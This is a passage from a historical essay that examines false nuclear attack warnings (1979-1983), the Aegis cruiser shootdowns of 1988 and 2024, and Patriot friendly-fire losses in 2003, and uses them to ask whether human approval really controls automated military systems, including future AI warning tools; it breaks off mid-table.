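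The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply insulting and was disturbed by what he saw as complacency about false alerts.

### June 1980: the faulty chip

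The next failure did not look like a realistic attack. On 28 May 1980, the screen at SAC showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and the screen at the backup centre in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. The command posts called no conference, though NORAD began a technical investigation. Six days later, the false numbers came back and stayed longer. Pavel Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, has reconstructed the night of 3 June from several official accounts that do not fully agree. The times are for Washington:

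| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:29 | SAC's screen has cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
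| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

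At one point, a display indicated that 220 missiles had already landed. Officers told Hart and Goldwater that they had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that put NORAD's results into messages. NORAD sent these messages continuously to test the lines. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. NORAD could not see the false figures because it had no display of what it was sending to the other posts. The chip may not fully account for the false warnings. Podvig notes that it does not quite explain the 9,000 missiles in May, and Brown told Carter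 that NORAD had been unable to reproduce the suspected circuit's failure in tests.

NORAD took only three minutes to report that no sensor had detected a launch, which is reassuring, but the half hour that followed is less so. Hart and Goldwater accepted that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this explanation "way too generous", since the conference triggered new precautions ten minutes after NORAD had judged the information false. He blames the checklists, which gave officers no way to record that they did not trust the display.

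On the afternoon of 6 June, the false missiles reappeared while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. SAC again had its crews start their engines. NORAD formally rejected the warning after about three and a half minutes, but SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false display. GAO lists a threat assessment conference that day. This is probably a mistake, because Odom wrote that afternoon in a White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that officers had kept the incident from reaching that level.

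SAC responded quickly because its duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. After June, the officer was instructed to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting them, under most conditions. NORAD also changed the format of its test messages and installed a display of what it was sending.

Sources disagree on the date of the best-known story from these alarms. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when a third call reported that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), in the magazine *Arms Control Today*, dates them to June 1980. The hour and the figure of 2,200, which contains only twos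 and zeros, suggest June, but Gates blamed exercise tapes, which suggests November.

### September 1983: Stanislav Petrov

No comparable official chronology exists for the Soviet alarm. According to the usual account, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty near Moscow in the early hours of 26 September 1983 when the Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. An alert went automatically to the general staff. Tension was high because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard three weeks earlier. Petrov judged the report false in less than five minutes, largely on a guess, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He later explained that an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, he also distrusted the new system,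 and the ground radars did not confirm the launches. The usual explanation for the error is that a satellite registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the flame of a rocket.

The alarm itself is fairly well attested. Yuri Votintsev, a retired Soviet missile defence commander, made it public in an interview in 1993. A semi-official Russian history also mentions it, though it gives the month as July. But the evidence for the timing and for Petrov's reasoning comes mostly from interviews he gave years later. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a hostile Russian account, points out that these interviews are inconsistent. In some, Petrov says the rules forbade him to use information from the soldiers at the monitors, and in others he says their lack of confirmation helped him decide. He also gave several different reasons for his discharge from the army.

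Petrov's importance depends on what would have happened if he had confirmed the alarm. According to Physics Today, Soviet leaders would almost certainly have retaliated against an attack, but Petrov did not decide whether one was under way. Vasily Lata, a retired Russian general quoted by the PIR Center, said that the satellites were still on trial and not yet part of the control system. A higher warning centre would have checked the alarm against other sensors before it reached the leadership. Soviet forces also generally planned to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, rather than on warning alone. Petrov was therefore probably not the only thing preventing a nuclear war. Still, he made a sound decision under pressure, and nobody knows how his frightened superiors would have reacted to a confirmed warning at such a tense time.

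### Luck or redundancy

Brown told Carter that in November 1979 "the systems worked as designed". Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that in June 1980 the machines had produced false information, but people had evaluated it correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. Both men considered it prudent to send the bomber crews to their aircraft, because bombers had very little time to escape an attack and could not have attacked anything without many more steps, all under senior control.

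Scott Sagan disputed this kind of reassurance in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which tested normal accidents theory against high reliability theory. He chose American nuclear forces because they should have suited high reliability theory. Their leaders gave safety high priority, spent heavily on it and commanded disciplined crews. In a summary of the book, he gives three reasons why accidents remained likely. Extra safety devices often create hidden ways for several parts of a complex organisation to fail together. Tight coupling spreads a failure quickly. People inside the organisation also have interests that prevent them from learning from near accidents.

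The alarms support much of this. NORAD sent test messages to reveal broken lines, but a faulty chip turned them into false reports of an attack. Officials often blamed the chip or the tape rather than the design that let one small fault reach several command posts. Sagan also thought the outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if the two countries had been in a crisis. A similar false alarm had occurred during the Cuban Missile Crisis, on 28 October 1962, when a radar station detected a satellite near Cuba while someone was running a test tape of a Soviet attack. For a while, the station reported a real attack.

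Hart and Goldwater's figures allow a rough estimate of how often a computer error might coincide with a suspicious signal. There were 147 conferences on possible threats in 18 months, or about 98 a year. If NORAD's computers produce three errors a year, each error and each suspicious signal lasts ten minutes, and they occur independently, an error would overlap with a suspicious signal about once in 90 years. During a crisis, however, there could be more missile tests and alerts, and officers would be readier to believe a warning. An overlap alone would not be enough to start a war, because officers would still have the other sensors and leaders would still have to decide how to respond.

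High reliability theorists could reply that the organisation did learn. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980, and a false display on its own no longer sent SAC's crews running to their bombers. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, written by a safety engineer with nearly 40 years' experience, attributes the lack of disasters mostly to very conservative engineering and expresses concern that designers will be tempted to replace it with new and untrustworthy techniques. But the learning was incomplete. GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events had not stopped and that NORAD's computers and those of other commands processed data differently.

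Ding's theory, which traces accidents to early decisions about software, also has some support. NORAD's new computer system came from eight contractors under four contract offices. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs made NORAD use standard computers that GAO found inadequate for missile warning, and the system was about five years late. However, GAO found no evidence that the purchasing process caused the false alerts. It blamed faulty procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages, and concluded that the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 were preventable. The refusal to pay for a separate test computer is the clearest case of an early decision that led to a false alarm.

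Sagan's argument is stronger as a warning about what could have happened in a crisis than as an account of how the alarms ended. In the American cases, independent data contradicted the false display within minutes, and several officers in different places noticed. Designers had provided the separate channels for this purpose. Luck played a part only in that nothing else went wrong at the same time.

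### Promises of human control

Nuclear governments now respond to worries about AI mainly by promising that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Antony Blinken, as American secretary of state, said that AI should have no part in deciding how and when to use a nuclear weapon. Biden and Xi made a joint statement on human control in Lima in November 2024. It was a notable agreement between rivals, but it included no means of verification and did not mention warning systems.

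Such promises rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but they still allow a government to use AI to interpret satellite data, combine reports or estimate how likely it is that an attack is under way. A president could then make the decision personally but base it on a machine's mistake. The American policy of 2022 goes further than the Lima statement, because it keeps a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out. But it does not specify what the people in the loop must be able to check, and there were also people at every step in June 1980.

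Podvig notes that during the June alarms, officers gave a good deal of weight to a screen of random numbers even though their direct sensor data showed no attack. He asks what they would have done with an assessment from a sophisticated AI program, and points out that calling NORAD might not have helped if NORAD did not know how the program had reached its conclusion. But he doubts that AI is fundamentally different from older computers. He thinks it matters more how the network is designed and what assumptions shape its procedures, such as the expectation that an attack could come at any minute.

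AI could remove the three clues that exposed the faulty chip. A program that combined all the sensor data could send every command post the same picture, so their displays would no longer conflict. Its errors might look plausible, with missiles rising from real bases on sensible paths, much as the November 1979 simulation looked convincing at first. And if officers received only the program's conclusions, they could not see that the satellites had detected nothing. A government could avoid much of this danger by keeping a direct display of sensor data and requiring officers to consult it, as SAC did after June 1980. It could also use AI to look for contradictions between sensors, which might expose a false alarm sooner. But a government could keep a promise about who makes the final decision without taking either precaution.

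### The four questions

Officers had time to correct all three errors. They needed less than six minutes in November 1979, about three in June 1980 and, by Petrov's account, less than five in 1983, while intercontinental missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive. The same corrections might have come too late for missiles from a submarine near the coast, for which some American radars gave only three to seven minutes' warning.

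The American faults were largely foreseeable. Nobody could have predicted which chip would fail, but it was poor design to use a message that became an attack warning when a few digits changed. NORAD had also asked for a separate test computer before November 1979. It is less clear whether the Soviet false alarm was foreseeable. Petrov knew that the new system had flaws, but according to Lata the alarm took the officers on duty completely by surprise.

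People stopped all three alarms. In the United States, officers at several posts reached the same conclusion, so the outcome did not depend on one unusual person. One man's judgement is the best-known part of the Soviet case, but several levels of command stood between him and a launch.

None of the alarms led to escalation. The Soviet government's known response to the 1979 alarm was a diplomatic complaint, made several days later, after press reports. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed the American alert at the time. After the June alarms, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one, which might then set off another American alert. One official would say only, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

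## Two Aegis cruisers that fired on the wrong aircraft, 1988 and 2024

The captain of a warship can decide alone to fire, whereas an officer who believed a false missile warning could only raise an alert. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American fighters over the Red Sea and destroyed one. Both ships used Aegis, a combat system that connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles.

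### What Aegis does and what its crew decides

Aegis detects objects at long range and can follow several hundred at once. It gives each one a track number, shares the tracks with other ships over a radio data link, and matches targets with weapons. According to *Machine Failing*, it could also automate much of the sequence from tracking a target to firing at it. On the *Vincennes* in 1988, though, the missiles launched only after the captain turned a key, so a person was in the loop.

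The crew also had to decide what each object was. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. He made the point in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. A crew had to weigh an aircraft's course, speed, altitude and radar emissions, and whether it answered radio calls. They could also query it with identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which prompts a transponder on the aircraft to reply with a code. In the Gulf, a Mode II code suggested an Iranian military aircraft. Airliners used Mode III, but warplanes sometimes did too, so a Mode III reply did not prove an aircraft was harmless.

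In the *Vincennes*'s combat information centre, the room from which officers direct the ship in combat, the captain and his senior advisers faced four large screens showing a map of the surrounding area. The screens could display an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its current altitude. To find out whether it was climbing or diving, someone had to compare the altitude figures on a small console display over several seconds.

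### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980 and were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. The US Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers there in 1987. In May of that year, an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate *Stark* by mistake. Afterwards, the United States stressed to its captains that they did not have to be shot at before responding. By July 1988, Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that its air force shared with airlines. American intelligence had also warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend.

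On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at a helicopter from the *Vincennes*. The cruiser, which Ding places inside Iranian territorial waters, went after the boats and opened fire at 10:13 local time. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, set the crew's testimony beside the data that Aegis had recorded. Distances are in nautical miles:

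| Local time | Distance from ship | Recorded altitude (feet) | On the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | The radar detects the airliner |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule and rules out Flight 655, which is 27 minutes late |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew begins radio warnings |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The supervisor reports a possible F-14, and an operator puts that label on the large screens |
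| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles, and an officer suggests that the aircraft may be commercial |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds his fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | The captain decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 8 | 13,540 | Two missiles hit the airliner |

The airliner climbed steadily inside its assigned air corridor and sent only a civilian code. The F-14 report probably came from a mistake with the IFF equipment. The supervisor selected the airliner as it took off and left the equipment set for almost 90 seconds, but the area it was querying stayed near the airport, where a military plane on the ground may have replied. The weather that morning carried radio signals unusually far.

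Nobody aboard the airliner answered the warnings. The *Vincennes* issued five on the military distress frequency and four on the international one, describing the aircraft by its course and speed. Fogarty's team thought such warnings left pilots unsure which aircraft the ship was warning. The captain, Will Rogers, had his headquarters' agreement to fire at 20 miles but waited because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals that would confirm an attack.

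About 18 miles away, the crew of the frigate *Sides* watched the same aircraft. Their captain judged that it was not a threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship, and some of the crew said excitedly that it was an airliner. According to Rogers, nobody passed this assessment to the *Vincennes*.

The Pentagon's first public account was also wrong. Crowe was repeating what the crew believed when he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, that the aircraft had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, outside the air corridor.

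### Why the crew reported a descent

Aegis had the correct altitude and showed the aircraft climbing, but several people on the ship reported that it was descending. The most persistent was the tactical information coordinator, who kept the senior officers informed over an internal voice circuit and whose own display showed the climb. Fogarty could not explain this from the evidence he had, so he asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts or rejects information that does not fit.

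The sailor's behaviour is consistent with scenario fulfilment. He was certain that an F-14 was attacking, used every gap on the circuit to warn people who seemed distracted by the gunboats, and ended up yelling. Recent experience had also prepared the crew to expect a warplane. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times, and 125 of those challenges went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But the diagnosis is hard to test, because almost any error towards what a frightened crew expected would count as scenario fulfilment. It also does not explain how the sailor arrived at the wrong numbers.

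Ding prefers an explanation based on the display design and the amount of information the crew had to handle. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe, who had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of the same kind, recalls screaming at his boss about it. He lost the argument, and operators had to work out the change in altitude in their heads or on paper. Jaffe also says that after RCA sent its software requirements to the Navy for review, the Navy met with the company once, for a few hours.

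Crowe's endorsement gives this account some unexpected support. He insisted that Aegis had performed as designed, but he recommended looking for a way to put "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. He and the defense secretary had visited a mock-up of the system and thought that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. The crew also had to cope with a jammed gun, and the *Vincennes* turned so sharply to aim the other one that books and equipment fell off the desks. So many people were using the internal circuit that it worked badly, and they had to keep switching between two channels.

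Fogarty's team considered whether listeners in such conditions might have mistaken distances for altitudes. The figures make this plausible. During the last minute or so, the aircraft's distance fell from 14 miles to 8 while its altitude rose from about 12,000 feet to 13,500. Anyone who heard "twelve, ten, eight" and took the numbers for thousands of feet would have thought the aircraft was diving steeply. But a missing indicator explains the crew's difficulty in following the altitude better than it explains their failure to check it. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, noted that Rogers's main air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on the console directly in front of him. The adviser passed on the false report without checking it.

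Rogers blamed a confusion of track numbers, and Dotterway found support for his account. The *Vincennes* and the *Sides* detected the airliner at almost the same moment. The *Vincennes* assigned it the number 4474, while the *Sides*, which was using another ship's numbers, assigned it 4131. Aegis merged the two tracks under 4131 and released 4474 for reuse without alerting anyone. The destroyer *Spruance* then assigned 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship relayed that track to the *Vincennes*. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" In this account, an operator typed in the number and read out the altitude and speed of the A-6, which was descending.

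The tapes show that someone did call up track 4474 at 10:22, for five seconds, and that it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet. One crew member remembered an altitude of 12,000 feet at about that time, when the airliner was thousands of feet lower. But nobody recorded what the crew said to one another, and Rogers had an interest in an explanation that shifted blame from his ship. The timing also fits that explanation poorly. Crowe wrote that Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, most of a minute after it passed the 20-mile point. A five-second look at the wrong aircraft also does not explain why the coordinator kept reporting a descent until the missiles left the ship.

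Witnesses' memories cannot settle whether the airliner was descending before it was hit. One crew member recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at a distance of six miles. Fogarty's team recognised that the airliner was at this altitude 33 seconds after the missiles struck, when it was falling into the sea. The identification supervisor also remembered 7,800 feet, so some of the evidence for a descent may be memories of the falling wreckage's altitude.

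If the track numbers did cause the error, the accident fits normal accidents theory well, because several ships and an aircraft over another body of water affected one another through a feature that the crew could not see working. Ding replies that developers who let a system silently change an aircraft's number should have predicted that a crew might keep using the old one, and that an alert would have been a simple remedy.

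The Fogarty report also contains evidence for an organisational explanation. For service in the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer from the usual console to a seat beside him, leaving the console to a less experienced officer who had not finished qualifying for the post. The officer beside Rogers had to advise him and also report to headquarters by radio on both the gunboats and the aircraft. Crist concluded that the change had removed a second check on the information reaching the captain. Gene Rochlin and the other researchers who studied aircraft carriers had attributed the ships' safety partly to many people listening in and comparing what they heard with what they knew. Many people were listening on the *Vincennes* too, but they accepted the altitude the coordinator reported without checking it.

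The evidence on this point seems unusually good to me, because it does not depend on where the false altitude came from.

A glance at the adviser's console would have exposed the error, whether it came from a misread display, a misheard distance or the wrong track.

Officials disagreed about whether the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and the crew would have treated any unidentified aircraft from that airport as hostile. If Crowe was right, a better display would not have saved the airliner. The decision to fight gunboats so close to a busy airport would be more to blame, because the captain could not get the extra time there that Aegis's long-range radar provides on the open sea.

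### How Iran read the shootdown

Iran's government called the shootdown deliberate and took its complaint to the UN Security Council and later to the International Court of Justice. American officials in 1988 put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight, and they disciplined nobody on the ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

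Iran did not openly attack American forces in response. The fight with the gunboats ended nine minutes after the missiles hit. About two weeks later, Iran accepted a UN resolution calling for a ceasefire with Iraq, which took effect on 20 August. Some historians think that Iranian leaders took the shootdown as a sign that the United States was ready to join the war against them. Iraq's recent victories gave them good reason to stop fighting anyway. If the shootdown did influence them, they mistook an accident for a threat and became more cautious.

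### The *Gettysburg*

In late 2024, the *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The group had entered the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking merchant ships and the US Navy. The Navy released a 152-page investigation of the shootdown in December 2025 but blacked out many of its conclusions.

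The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It rejoined the group three days before the shootdown and took no part in planning the air strike on Yemen that the carrier launched on 21 December. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

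Several systems that should have shown the crew where friendly aircraft were did not work properly. Link 16, a data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. The IFF equipment had broken down repeatedly during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The ship also reduced its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

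Observers on the *Gettysburg* believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The crew tagged two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier as "unknown", then mistook them for cruise missiles. Air Force Times puts the firing at 23:25 to 23:26 Greenwich time on 21 December, about 2:25 a.m. on 22 December in the Red Sea, while TWZ puts it "shortly before 2 a.m." local time. The Greenwich figure is more precise and matches the investigation's timing of the events that followed.

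The crew of the first jet saw a missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was chasing a drone. They ejected when it turned toward them, and the missile destroyed their aircraft. About a minute later, a second crew saw another missile turn toward them. The pilot accelerated, the missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire.

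At 23:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what was supposed to be an enemy missile. Then someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the group, gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. The two launches came about a minute apart, so an order after two or three minutes would not have helped either jet but would have protected any others still in the air. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators also concluded the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. He would have had roughly a minute to do so.

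The investigators judged Hodges more severely than Crowe had judged Rogers. Crowe considered it reasonable for a captain to rely on his crew's reports, even when those reports were wrong. The later investigators assessed Hodges's decision against all the information available to him and called it wrong and preventable, though they also blamed actions beyond his control. Hodges left his post in January 2025.

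### Whether the Navy learned

After the *Vincennes* shootdown, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to modify the displays on Aegis cruisers and to test operators psychologically for combat. Neither measure addressed what went wrong on the *Gettysburg*. The *Vincennes*'s crew misreported accurate altitude data, whereas the *Gettysburg*'s crew had poor data on identity and assumed that their equipment was working. The *Gettysburg* error is closer to automation bias, because the crew missed a problem that the machine did not flag.

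In both cases, people nearby had information that could have prevented the shot, but it did not reach the captain in a form that made him stop. In 1988, the crew of the *Sides* had correctly judged the airliner harmless. Investigators of the 2024 shootdown found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it but did not provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. Neither air-defence crew had a habit as effective as the carrier deck crew's duty to halt operations when it sees danger.

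The Navy was also still discovering some software problems late. In 1988, congressional auditors criticised Aegis's tests as unrealistic, partly because crews could work out roughly when and from where the mock attacks would come. Operations by more than 30 American warships in the Red Sea tested the system realistically, and the Navy found that the IFF fault affected ships throughout the fleet. Since the shootdown, it has spent over $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies and has started 15 training initiatives. Officials praised the contractors for making repairs quickly. The quick repairs improved on the process Jaffe described, but some of the warnings came before the accident. According to Business Insider, early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system that lets the *Gettysburg* work with other units.

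The rest of the campaign offers limited support for high reliability theory. By the time of the shootdown, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times. One mistaken shootdown against 200 attacks would be an error rate of 0.5 per cent, which is creditable for tired crews under fire. But success against missiles is a poor test of whether a crew can recognise a friend, because a ship that fired at everything would do equally well. A better measure would be how often crews correctly held their fire when friendly aircraft approached, which cannot be worked out from the number of Houthi attacks. Luck also prevented a mistaken shootdown in February 2024, when a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American drone and missed because of a technical fault in its radar.

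On 6 May 2025, an arresting cable on the *Truman* failed and a Super Hornet went into the sea. Investigators found that sailors had reassembled the arresting gear improperly that morning and that one of them had probably skipped a visual inspection. They blamed poor oversight, too few staff, fatigue and the pace of combat. The accident is another reason for caution, because high reliability theorists had admired the care that carrier crews took with this gear.

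*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) lists too little joint training, backup and cohesion as the causes of the *Gettysburg* shootdown. It quotes Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second-highest officer, as saying in response to the investigations that the Navy is "committed to being a learning organization". High reliability theorists would have named the same weaknesses, so their theory explains the accident quite well. But the accident also suggests that a navy has trouble maintaining joint training, backup and cohesion through months of combat.

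### The four questions

The crew of the *Vincennes* had time to correct the altitude, which would have taken seconds to check, but perhaps not to identify the aircraft. Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire, and Crist estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. The captain of the *Sides* reached the right conclusion in the same few minutes, but gunboats were not attacking his ship and the airliner was not flying toward it.

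The danger to airliners was foreseeable. On 8 June 1988, a British Airways flight followed an American warship's instruction to turn and nearly hit another civilian aircraft. The reuse of a track number was harder to predict, though testing with experienced crews might have exposed it.

Rogers could have stopped the engagement by not turning the key. His headquarters could have refused permission, but it had no live data link and depended on what the *Vincennes* reported. A second person therefore approved the engagement without independent information about the aircraft, whereas separate sensors had exposed the false missile warnings. The shootdown did not escalate the conflict, even though Iran considered it deliberate.

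The *Gettysburg* case gives less support to the idea that machines have become too fast to supervise. Investigators found that people in the strike group had enough time to intervene, and some of them already knew about the equipment faults. Several could have intervened, but none did before the second launch. The accident was not a real test of escalation, because both jets were American and the Houthis had no attack to misinterpret.

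## Patriot missiles that shot down friendly aircraft, 2003

The US Army's Patriot has a mode in which the system fires unless someone intervenes, whereas the captain of the *Vincennes* had to turn a key before the ship could launch a missile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to the jet.

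### Semi-automatic and automatic fire

According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the Patriot's computer tracks and classifies an object in semi-automatic mode, but an operator has to authorise the shot. In automatic mode, the operator only supervises and can intervene. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to stop the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where a mistaken shot would have been a minor concern. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace crowded with friendly planes. Hawley's early studies found its software "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use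 the automatic mode.

The Army changed its mind about Patriot's automatic mode because of ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scuds because the process was too complicated and too fast for a person to take part in each step. Despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, the Army was delighted with Patriot after the war. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 urging caution about the automatic mode, but it had no effect. The Army later staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training.

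In 2003, Patriot's task was again to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, counted nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

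With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a very accurate classifier will produce a lot of false alarms. If Patriot had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. The crews had little practice in telling the difference. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

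### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Tornado was returning to an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The crew queried the object with IFF equipment, got no reply and launched.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes several failures that had to coincide. The software identified anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path, and the Tornado's descent met its criteria, which were broad enough to cover the many types of missile available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit.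 The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, although a transponder without power would not have answered in that mode either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Tornado's planned route home did not allow for the positions of the Patriots.

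According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. Neither document explains when its count starts, so one may cover the whole time the object was on the screen and the other only the last part. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

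American investigators found no negligence. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the crew had fired within the rules and in "perceived self-defense", and that nobody faced discipline. That seems fair to the crew, who had been told to expect missiles and would have risked their lives by waiting to confirm the threat. But the incident casts doubt on human approval as a safeguard because, in the British account, the people who decided to launch got almost everything they knew about the target from the software that had misclassified it.

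### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. *Machine Failing* records that the missile destroyed the battery, while FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* mentions only its radar. The U.S. Army (2004) reported no deaths or injuries. This was the closest event in 2003 to the clash between two drone swarms that Altmann and Sauer imagine, because an automated system sent a threatening signal and the pilot, who could not tell that it was a mistake, fired in response. However, the incident ended after one shot, and both forces were on the same side.

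Pilots knew that Patriots might shoot them down. Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18 from the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, wrote in his last email home that avoiding Patriots was one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003). On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed him near Karbala as he returned from a mission.

By then, commanders had introduced a precaution. After the loss of the Tornado, they wanted a second look at each target before Patriot fired, but they also wanted to keep the automatic mode for ballistic missiles. They therefore had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could go on tracking and classifying objects, but it had nothing to fire until someone made a launcher ready. The effect of making one ready depended on the mode:

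| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
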